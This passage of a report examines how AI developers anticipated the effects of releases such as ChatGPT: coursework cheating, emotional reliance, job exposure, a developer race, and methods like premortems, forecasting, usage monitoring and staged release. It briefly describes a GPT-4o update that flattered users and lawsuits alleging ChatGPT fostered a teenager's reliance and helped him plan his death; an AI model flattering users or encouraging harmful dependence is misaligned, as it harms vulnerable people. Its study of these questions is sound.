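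The company changed the model's instructions within about three days and restored an earlier version soon afterwards. It also promised to test for flattery and to let testers' concerns block a launch even when the metrics were good. It could make these changes because it controlled the product, but it could not reverse ChatGPT's effect on coursework by itself.

Complaints about ChatGPT continued after OpenAI withdrew the flattering update. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI in California. They alleged that ChatGPT had drawn him away from his family and helped him plan his death. He died two weeks before OpenAI released the update, so it can't have played a part. OpenAI denied responsibility in its court reply that November. It said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had broken its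 terms of use by getting around its safeguards.

Other families sued, and US states followed in 2026. According to Tech Policy Press, Florida sued in June and eight more state attorneys general in October, alleging that OpenAI had presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. OpenAI pointed to its "industry-leading age-specific protections" and said it wanted to work with states on policy for the whole industry. Even if courts accept these allegations, a handful of terrible cases can't show how common harmful reliance is. But the cases do suggest that "further study" was a weak response to a risk OpenAI had already observed in its own tests.

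### Jobs

OpenAI's forecast about work was far more detailed. *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023), written mostly by people at OpenAI, used a US government database of 19,265 tasks in 1,016 occupations. For each task, human reviewers and GPT-4 judged whether a language model, or software built on one, could at least halve the time a person needed to do it at the same quality. If it could, the paper called the task "exposed".

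"GPTs are GPTs" estimated that about 80% of American workers had at least a tenth of their tasks exposed to language models, and that about 19% had at least half. These figures depended heavily on what other companies built. With a language model alone, workers could do about 15% of all tasks much faster, but with added software the share rose to between 47% and 56%. Better-paid jobs tended to be more exposed, as did jobs that involved programming and writing.

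The same level of exposure can lead to job losses or to none. Suppose half of a worker's time goes on exposed tasks, and AI halves the time those tasks take. The same work now takes 75% of the time. An employer could cut a quarter of the jobs, or keep everyone if customers wanted a third more work (1 ÷ 0.75 = 1.33). Eloundou and colleagues did not predict which would happen or when. They stated that exposure didn't distinguish between helping workers and replacing them.

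More than three years later, economists still disagree about the outcome. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used payroll records for millions of American workers up to June 2026. They found no widespread loss of jobs. But employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations had fallen by about 11% since November 2022, while it had grown by about 10% for people of the same age in less exposed ones. Employment in the first group was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the second (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). The gap had been 15% a year earlier, and experienced workers had no comparable gap.

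The gap seems to come mainly from employers hiring fewer young people, not from dismissals. It is concentrated in occupations where people tend to use AI to automate tasks. Where people use it more to support their own work, employment has been flat or rising.

It is less clear that AI caused the gap. In a summary of their results, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that the gap shrinks when they account for education, that some of the trends began before generative AI was widely used, and that the gap is larger in their payroll data than in national surveys. But the gap remains when they exclude technology firms, and it kept widening long after interest rates peaked. AI seems likely to explain some of the gap, but these data can't show how much.

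The evidence from France is similar. *Generative AI* (Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, Banque de France, October 2026) found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the drop at 75,000 hires a year among people aged 21 to 29. However, fewer contracts were ending too, and firms that used AI intensively did not differ significantly from others in total employment. *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (French Treasury, 2026) concluded that nobody could yet determine AI's overall effect on employment, partly because firms' use of it was still modest.

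The 2023 forecast was useful because Brynjolfsson and colleagues used its exposure scores to find the occupations where young people were falling behind. But it gave everyone in an occupation the same score, whether they were a new graduate or had 20 years' experience, so it could not have predicted that young workers in particular would fall behind. A government that wanted to prepare in 2023 would have known roughly which occupations to watch, but not whether to expect mass unemployment or a difficult few years for graduates.

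### A race between developers

The most successful of these predictions was Anthropic's, about other AI companies. Its post *Core views on AI safety* (2023) warned that rapid progress in AI could trigger "competitive races" in which companies or countries deployed untrustworthy systems. The same post states that Anthropic trained the first version of its chatbot Claude in the spring of 2022 and chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. The company began to deploy Claude once the best public models had nearly caught up.

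Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, held Claude back in the summer of 2022 to avoid triggering a race to build bigger and perhaps more dangerous systems, according to Perrigo's *Inside Anthropic, the AI Company*, a TIME article based partly on a May 2024 interview with him. "I suspect it was the right thing to do," Amodei told Perrigo, "but it's not totally clear-cut." In February 2026 Amodei repeated on a podcast that Anthropic had feared an arms race. He called the decision "very commercially expensive", according to Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026).

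All of these statements date from after ChatGPT's launch, when it was easy to see that a race had begun. They also make Anthropic look good, and it markets itself as the careful company. Its decision not to release is better evidence than the later explanations, because it had about 50 employees and was holding back a product that could have made it famous. Fear of a race was probably one reason among several, since the 2023 post gives safety research as the priority and Perrigo also mentions further internal testing.

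OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months after Amodei's decision. Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine Bing in February 2023. In March OpenAI released GPT-4, Google opened its chatbot Bard to the public, and Anthropic released Claude. Perrigo describes a "frenzy of hype and investment" that reshaped the technology industry. By 2024 Anthropic had raised more than $7 billion and released a model that was, by some measures, the best available to the public.

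This is close to a fair test of what Amodei feared. Another company released a similar product, and competitors hurried to respond. Large companies were already investing in AI, so a race might have started without ChatGPT, but the launch almost certainly made it start sooner.

If releasing Claude would have had the same effect as releasing ChatGPT, Anthropic's decision to hold it back delayed the AI race by only about three months. Amodei compared the problem to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, although both would be better off if they cooperated. A company that waits loses customers, but the public benefits only if every other company waits too. Some critics add that Anthropic increases the pressure on its rivals just by building leading models.

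OpenAI also worried about a race, and asked forecasters about it before releasing GPT-4. Both companies saw this effect more clearly than the others, perhaps because they knew more about their competitors than about exam boards. They knew who their competitors were, what those competitors could build and how they would feel about losing.

### Do the errors run in one direction?

These cases suggest that developers may overestimate deliberate misuse and underestimate the effects of ordinary use. OpenAI feared propagandists, who did less than it expected, and gave too little attention to students with deadlines and people who wanted comfort.

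Five cases are too few to establish this pattern, and only three of them fit it. On jobs, OpenAI's researchers said too little about the size of the effect to have been wrong about it, and a reader who took "80% of workers" as a forecast of disruption would so far have overestimated it. The race between developers was neither misuse nor ordinary use by customers. If overestimates and underestimates were equally common, the other three cases would all fit by luck one time in eight. A lucky fit is more likely than that, because the pattern was drawn from the same cases.

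This pattern also depends on what counts as misuse. A student who submits ChatGPT's essay is deliberately breaking a rule, and OpenAI listed essay fraud as a misuse in 2020. If coursework counts, OpenAI underestimated a misuse and the pattern disappears. The evidence that developers overestimate misuse comes from misinformation alone, and somebody who had looked at hacking or fraud instead might have reached the opposite conclusion. Developers also work harder to prevent misuse than most other harms, which should make their warnings about it look exaggerated even when they were right.

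There is better evidence for the narrower claim that developers have paid more attention to malicious users than to ordinary ones. OpenAI monitored forums for attackers in 2019 and again for GPT-3, and in 2025 it acknowledged that the safety tests that could stop a launch were mostly about malicious users. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Don't Panic Yet*, a review of the evidence on AI and elections, warns that a focus on misuse can divert attention from other harms. The focus is reasonable where an attack could kill many people, but it leaves a good chance that developers will miss a harm involving no attacker.

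The clearest similarity among the five cases is that the company never published a usable estimate of how much harm the effect would do, although somebody there knew it could happen. The table compares the cases, counting Aaronson's lecture as part of OpenAI's record on coursework.

| Effect, and who predicted it | That it could happen | When | How large | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-written coursework (OpenAI, 2019–2022) | Yes | Roughly right, but only weeks ahead | Launch team's guess at user numbers far too low | A watermark, which OpenAI held back until 2026 |
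| Misinformation (OpenAI, 2019) | Yes | Too early | Probably too high, on the evidence up to 2024 | Release in stages, with unclear benefit |
| Emotional reliance (OpenAI, 2024) | Yes, from signs in its own tests | No date | No estimate | Further study, not yet part of launch tests in April 2025 |
| Changes in employment (OpenAI, 2023) | Yes, by occupation | Declined to predict | Tasks affected, but not jobs lost | No specific remedy |
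| A race between developers (Anthropic, 2022) | Yes | Right: after the release of a powerful chatbot | Serious, but no figure | Hold back its own chatbot, which gained about three months |

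## What could developers do to foresee more?

Researchers have proposed many ways to anticipate the effects of a release. Most help developers think of more possible harms, but OpenAI had already listed essay fraud in 2020, so this was not its main problem with ChatGPT. Fewer would have shown how serious the effect might be, but two fairly cheap methods existed in autumn 2022. OpenAI could have asked lecturers to mark some of its model's essays, and it could have asked forecasters for a range of possible user numbers instead of a single guess.

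### Imagining harms

In a premortem, a team imagines that its project has already failed and works out why. *The premortem* gives the usual procedure, from the psychologist Gary Klein. The leader briefs the team on the plan, then announces that it has failed spectacularly. Each member writes down every reason they can think of, including ones they would normally be too polite to raise. They take turns reading out one reason each until the list is complete, and the project manager uses it to strengthen the plan.

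The evidence for premortems is thin but fairly encouraging. In a 1989 experiment, people who imagined an event had certainly happened gave about 30% more reasons for it than people who imagined it might happen. The experimenters didn't assess whether the extra reasons were any good, although Klein later described the result as a 30% improvement in identifying reasons correctly. The thesis *How to Catch a Black Swan* describes a more realistic test, in which 101 experienced managers and engineers had 45 minutes to find the risks in a real project's plan to fit a torpedo with a new kind of fuse. Teams that ran a premortem were better than teams that brainstormed at spotting the risks the real project had missed.

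OpenAI's staff could have run a premortem in an afternoon. If they had been asked to imagine that ChatGPT had failed, they would probably have thought of false answers, offensive replies and a lack of users, because they already expected those failures. But ChatGPT damaged coursework because it succeeded, so a better instruction would have been to imagine that it had become extremely popular and that people outside the company were angry about it. Somebody would then very likely have mentioned essays, especially if Aaronson had taken part.

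Some much larger exercises are now also called premortems. The Brookings Institution's *A new direction for students in an AI world* (2026) drew on consultations with more than 500 students, teachers, parents and technologists across 50 countries, a review of over 400 studies, and a Delphi panel, in which experts answer separately, see a summary of one another's answers and revise their own. It concluded that the risks of AI in children's education currently outweigh the benefits. Because the work came three years after ChatGPT's launch, much of it was closer to a review of existing effects than to a premortem. Penuel (2026), in *NEPC Review*, objects that the report doesn't systematically weigh its evidence or make clear who should carry out its 12 recommendations. OpenAI's 2020 list of misuses was far shorter but had much the same weakness.

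Developers could also ask people who might be affected to write stories about the future. For *Anticipating Impacts*, Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger (2023) recruited news consumers, content creators and technology developers across the European Union. Each wrote a story of about 300 words, set five years ahead, in which generative AI harmed the news. The main character belonged to the writer's own group, because people in a trial run had struggled to imagine anyone else. All three groups described job losses, but their other concerns differed. For example, only news consumers raised copyright, and only content creators worried about the line between journalism and advertising.

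Less than a year after ChatGPT's launch, Kieslich and colleagues collected 156 stories for a study of generative AI's effects and kept 119. They discarded 20 as off topic. Like universities, they also had to deal with text that a language model might have written, and they discarded 17 stories that showed signs of this, even though they had blocked pasting into the answer box.

The researchers wanted plausible stories rather than predictions, so they didn't test whether the stories came true. If students and lecturers had been asked in autumn 2022 to write about a free program that writes essays, they would surely have described cheating, and probably false accusations and a return to exam halls. Their stories would have given OpenAI more detail than the four words it wrote on essay fraud. But the number of people who write about a harm doesn't show how likely it is, and a vivid story can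 make an unlikely harm seem likely.

Software can also generate such examples. *RiskLens* (2026) describes several tools of this kind, including one that collects undesirable consequences of technology from online articles. In *AHA!* (Buçinca, Pham and colleagues, 2023), the user describes a planned system and a language model lists the people the system might affect. The program pairs each person with each type of error, such as a job applicant whom a hiring system wrongly rejects, and starts a sentence about how that person might suffer. Crowd workers and GPT-3 then complete it.

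Buçinca and colleagues generated 4,113 examples of possible harms for five systems and judged only 7% meaningless. Crowd workers and GPT-3 together came up with more kinds of harm than either did alone. Nine specialists who reviewed the results found harms they believed they would have missed, but some pointed out that the tool replaces the work of thinking up harms with reading through them.

The crowd workers took part between June and August 2022, so OpenAI could have run the same exercise with its own model before launching ChatGPT. The exercise would probably have missed the effect on coursework, because the program starts from a system's errors and a good essay isn't an error. OpenAI could have fixed this by adding a case in which the system does what the user wants.

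The best test of such a tool also shows how little a longer list helps. *Farsight* (Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024) presents a program of the same name that works inside prompt-writing software. It shows news reports of related AI incidents and suggests uses, affected people and harms. In the study, 42 people at Google first listed the harms of an email summariser unaided. They then practised on a different system, using either one of two versions of Farsight or a guide based on existing methods, and afterwards listed the harms of an article summariser unaided. On average, the two Farsight groups named 2.4 and 3.0 more harms than they had at first, while the group that used the guide named 0.14 fewer.

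Seven raters judged how likely and how severe each harm was, and the averages didn't change after practice. But the raters hardly agreed. Their agreement was 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. All seven had experience in responsible AI, and they were judging simple products. If they couldn't agree on which harms of an article summariser were likely, a developer with a list of several hundred possible harms of ChatGPT would have had little basis for ranking its use in student essays near the top.

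### Asking the people who run exams

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that experts in the relevant field, or people likely to suffer the harm, would have been better raters. For ChatGPT, that would have meant the people who set and mark exams. There seems to be no controlled test of how much developers' forecasts about an institution improve when they consult people who work there. Google's homework button is some evidence that consulting them would help, since instructors identified the problem as soon as they saw the product.

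A useful consultation would have included a test as well as a conversation. Suppose OpenAI had given three departments 30 GPT-3.5 essays to mix with their students' work, and markers had flagged two, about the same rate at which Reading's markers later flagged GPT-4's scripts. Even with so few essays, a true detection rate above 20% would have been very unlikely. The marks would also have given OpenAI a measurement of the essays' quality, rather than just Aaronson's impression that they deserved a B. Markers might have caught more essays by GPT-3.5 because it was weaker than GPT-4, but OpenAI would have wanted to know that too.

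This test would have covered the first part of foresight well and some of the fourth, because exam staff know which remedies they could afford and how long each would take. They would not have known any better than OpenAI how popular ChatGPT would be. They also have an interest in delaying a product that makes work for them, so a developer should give more weight to the marks they give than to how alarmed they are.

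Knowing whom to ask is harder. ChatGPT could have affected law firms, newspapers, search engines and many others, and OpenAI couldn't have run a marking exercise with all of them. Even an unranked list of harms is useful here, because a developer can look through it for institutions that rely on some task being difficult and contact those first.

### Trials and staged release

In a larger test, a developer would give a product to everyone at a few universities for a term and compare results there with those at similar universities. The testers need to be concentrated because a thousand of them might change the marks at one university but would have no noticeable effect if spread across a thousand.

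In the invented course from earlier, where 70% of students know the material, the share of good essays rises from 62% to 71% if half of the weaker students use AI. In a class of 400, that is an increase from 248 good essays to 284, and chance would produce a difference that large between two years less than one time in a hundred. If only one in ten of the weaker students use AI, there are about seven more good essays, which is within the normal variation between years. Comparing the essays with a supervised exam in the same course would help show whether the students had simply learned more.

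Such a trial could have shown how far coursework marks would fall in value once most students had the tool, which no other method could have measured before the launch. It has serious drawbacks, though. The marks count towards real degrees, so a university would need students' consent and a way to protect those who did the work themselves. Students also behave differently when they know somebody is studying their cheating. And the trial would take a term, while OpenAI decided to launch only about two weeks beforehand. It could have avoided this timing problem by running the trial earlier in 2022 with its existing models, which were nearly as capable.

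If OpenAI had released ChatGPT in stages, as it did GPT-3, the waiting list would have shown the demand within days, while the company could still limit access. OpenAI could also have warned universities before it let most students in.

But an early stage of a release can be falsely reassuring, as GPT-3's was. A harm that depends on how many people use the product will hardly show at 1% of the final number, so a developer should use the early stages to estimate demand and look for the harm directly, for example by having examiners mark the model's answers. It should also decide in advance what would make it stop the release, because a popular product is hard to hold back once people are waiting for it.

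### Forecasting

In a forecasting tournament, many people estimate the probabilities of events, and the organizers score the estimates once the outcomes are known. They often use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 70% for something that happens scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

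*Metaculus' predictions are much better than low-information priors* (Grilo, 2023) compares Metaculus's forecasting record on yes-or-no questions about AI with its record on all yes-or-no questions. The base-rate rows in the table cover slightly fewer questions than the other rows.

| Forecast | AI questions (64) | All questions (1,735) |
|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| Base rate of earlier questions in the same category | 0.248 | 0.247 |
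| Median of Metaculus users | 0.210 | 0.127 |
| Metaculus's weighted forecast | 0.160 | 0.122 |

The weighted forecast, which gives more influence to people with good records, beat the base rate by 0.088 on AI questions and 0.125 on all questions. Alexander gives 0.88 and 1.25, which seem to be the same differences with the decimal point misplaced. The improvement on AI questions was about 70% of the overall improvement, not about half, as he writes. The simple median did much worse on AI, scoring close to what always answering 50% would score.

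This doesn't prove that AI is harder to predict. In its own analysis, Metaculus suspects that its AI questions are harder than most, and points out that even an ideal forecaster scores badly on questions that are close to a toss-up. It also found that forecasters did better on AI questions with a numerical answer. Their median scored 0.096 on a comparable measure, against 0.172 for treating every value in the permitted range as equally likely. "How many people will use this?" has a numerical answer, but somebody still has to think to ask it and choose a sensible range.

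Between June and October 2022, shortly before ChatGPT's release, the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 people. Some were experts in the subjects concerned, and others were superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting competitions. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups were about equally accurate overall on the 38 questions settled by mid-2025. But both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more than the experts, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Language models scored much higher on tests of mathematics and general knowledge than participants had expected.

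Forecasters asked about ChatGPT that autumn would therefore probably have guessed too low. Their answers could still have been much more useful than OpenAI's betting pool, in which each person named one number and so left out any small chance of enormous popularity. Suppose the forecasters had given a 99% chance of 50,000 early users and a 1% chance of 100 million. The most likely outcome would have matched the staff's guesses, but the average would have been about a million, or 20 times as many. With a 10% chance of 100 million, the average would have been about 10 million. Even a small chance of that many users is a good reason to take precautions that take little effort.

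The forecasters would also have needed to estimate what share of those users were students and what share of those students would cheat. Errors in these estimates multiply. If the number of users and the two shares could each be off by a factor of three in either direction, the final number could be off by a factor of 27. That range may be too wide for a university to decide how many exam halls to book, but it could still justify a warning.

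Automated forecasts might eventually make it practical to do this for every release. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that a team of professional forecasters beat a team of the best AI forecasting bots in all four quarters it lists, the last of which was in spring 2025. Models have improved a lot since then, so that result is a poor guide to what they can do now.

### Watching how people use a product

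Monitoring after a release comes too late to foresee the first effects, but it can reveal a problem before anyone outside the company notices it. Anthropic described its monitoring system, Clio, in December 2024. Claude summarises each conversation, Clio groups similar summaries, and Claude then describes each group without private details. Staff can browse the groups without reading people's conversations. In Anthropic's own test on artificial conversations, Clio reconstructed the mix of topics with 94% accuracy.

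In April 2025, Anthropic's *How University Students Use Claude* used Clio to analyze about 575,000 conversations over 18 days from accounts with university email addresses. In nearly half of them, students sought an answer or a finished text with little back-and-forth. Some requests looked like cheating, such as asking for answers to multiple-choice tests or for a rewrite that would get past a plagiarism checker. But Anthropic couldn't tell a practice question from a real exam question, or see what students did with the answers. The sample also left out students who used personal email addresses.

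Chatterji and colleagues' 2025 study of ChatGPT, written with OpenAI, used software to classify a large sample of messages, so no researcher had to read them. About a tenth of the messages were requests for tutoring or teaching. In around two-thirds of the writing requests, users wanted ChatGPT to change text they had supplied, not to write something new. This is some evidence against the idea that most people use ChatGPT to avoid writing altogether, but the study covers all adult users, most of whom are not students with essays to write.

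In the first week of December 2022, OpenAI could have checked a random sample of 1,000 ChatGPT conversations for coursework. If 100 had looked like coursework, the true share would probably have been between 8% and 12%. OpenAI would then have known roughly how common coursework requests were before most universities had held their first meeting about ChatGPT. To find out how many of the resulting essays students handed in, it would have needed to work with universities, which have the marks and misconduct records but can't see the conversations.

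The same division applies to most society-level evaluation. Reuel and colleagues recommend policies that require developers to disclose what only they know, and stronger support for independent evaluators. They are writing about models' costs, data and labour, but the recommendation seems at least as sensible for usage data, since a company has an obvious reason to publish the figures that make its product look educational.

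### The case for learning from release

OpenAI's more basic answer is that no method used before a release can replace the release itself. In *Our approach to AI safety* (2023), the company argued that it can learn only so much in a laboratory because it can't predict all the ways people will use or abuse its technology.

With GPT-3, more time spent imagining harms might only have made OpenAI more confident about the wrong ones. The company had worried a great deal about political disinformation, but *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that the misuse OpenAI found included spam for dubious medical products and racist role-play.

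In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), OpenAI argued that a gradual transition to powerful AI is better than a sudden one because it gives people and institutions time to understand what is happening and adapt. ChatGPT's launch exposed universities to a weaker form of AI cheating first. If every developer had kept its chatbots private until 2026, universities would have gone straight from human ghostwriters to agents that can complete a whole online course.

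Universities did almost nothing about the warnings until students had ChatGPT, which strengthens this case. It is quite possible that only a release could have persuaded them, rather than a private briefing or published forecast.

Critics object first that the experiment burdens the public without its consent. OpenAI got the feedback, the users and eventually the revenue, while universities paid for new exams and honest students got less credible degrees. The philosopher Ibo van de Poel's *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2016) treats the introduction of a new technology as an experiment on society and adapts conditions from medical ethics to it. These include having no other reasonable way to learn about the risks, increasing the scale gradually, and being able and willing to stop.

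Requiring consent from everyone a chatbot might affect seems unreasonable, since nobody could get it and the public also got a useful product, at first for free. But van de Poel's first condition is more modest. It requires only that there be no other reasonable way to learn about a technology's risks and benefits, and ChatGPT's launch met it only in part. OpenAI could not reliably learn how popular ChatGPT would be without releasing it, but it could have learned that the essays would pass by having someone mark them.

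Critics also object that a release is hard to reverse, which is the second half of Collingridge's dilemma. Learning from release can work well for a fault in a model, as when OpenAI took only days to withdraw a GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users. But withdrawing ChatGPT in February 2023 would not have restored the essay as a reliable way to assess students.

OpenAI's answer is to release AI in small steps so that mistakes stay small. However, it measured those steps mainly by what the model could do, which made ChatGPT look like a tiny one. By number of users, it was probably the largest step any AI developer had taken. Gradual release would protect institutions better if developers took as much care over a large expected increase in users as over a large increase in ability.

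The steps also have to be far enough apart for people to adapt. Agents that could take a quiz arrived less than three years after ChatGPT, and more than a year before England's regulator published its detailed advice on assessment. A university that took three years to redesign its degrees would have finished with a system designed for a much weaker model. One company would find this hard to fix alone, because a developer that waits for universities may only give its rivals a head start.

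The last objection is that learning counts only if somebody acts on it. OpenAI's long delay over its watermark is a fair reason to doubt the company's promises, but it doesn't show that nobody learned from the release. Universities and regulators also learned from it, and some of them acted. Developers can best answer the objection by committing before a launch to what they will measure, who will see the results and which findings would make them change the product.

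### Adapting instead of predicting

Some researchers would put less effort into prediction and more into helping institutions cope. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) points out that a capability becomes harder to control as more developers acquire it, and that restrictions block good uses along with bad ones. The paper defines adaptation as reducing the harm expected from a given capability at a given level of use. Society can make harmful use less likely, stop that use from causing harm, or limit the damage afterwards. For coursework, these could mean, respectively, clear rules and penalties, supervised exams, and a chance for graduates to prove their skills again.

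In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change society over decades, because organisations take a long time to reorganise their work around a new technology. They are sceptical of policies that depend on a particular forecast, and prefer resilience, meaning measures that help society handle whatever happens.

The invented class of 100 from the start of this report shows why this is attractive. In that class, AI had made a good essay almost useless as evidence. Suppose the course also had a supervised exam as informative as the essay used to be, and that the two results were independent. Before ChatGPT, a student who did well on both would have had a 99% chance of knowing the material. Afterwards the chance would still be 96%, compared with 73% if the university had only the essay. The university would not have needed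 to predict ChatGPT, and the exam would also have exposed some of the ghostwriting.

Coursework also fits poorly with the idea that AI spreads slowly. Students needed no permission, training or budget to start using ChatGPT, so they changed their habits in weeks while their universities took years. Narayanan and Kapoor could reasonably reply that the universities adapted slowly, as they would expect. But harm can build up quickly when individuals adopt a tool faster than the institution that depends on them can respond.

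Adaptation needs some foresight as well. A university has limited money and hundreds of practices that might fail, so it can't protect them all. Bernardi and colleagues present adaptation as a complement to controlling AI, and their cycle for managing adaptation begins with identifying and assessing risks. At that stage, a university needs to know that a machine will soon be able to do a task its judgments rely on, but it doesn't need to know the launch date or the number of users.

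If developers may release what they like and everybody else must adapt, the burden falls on universities and on students who have already started their degrees. No institution is in a position to respond to some effects, such as a lonely person coming to rely on a chatbot. A developer can take on part of the burden by giving institutions early access to its models, sharing usage data with them and paying for some of the testing. Developers could have taken these steps in autumn 2022 without an accurate forecast.
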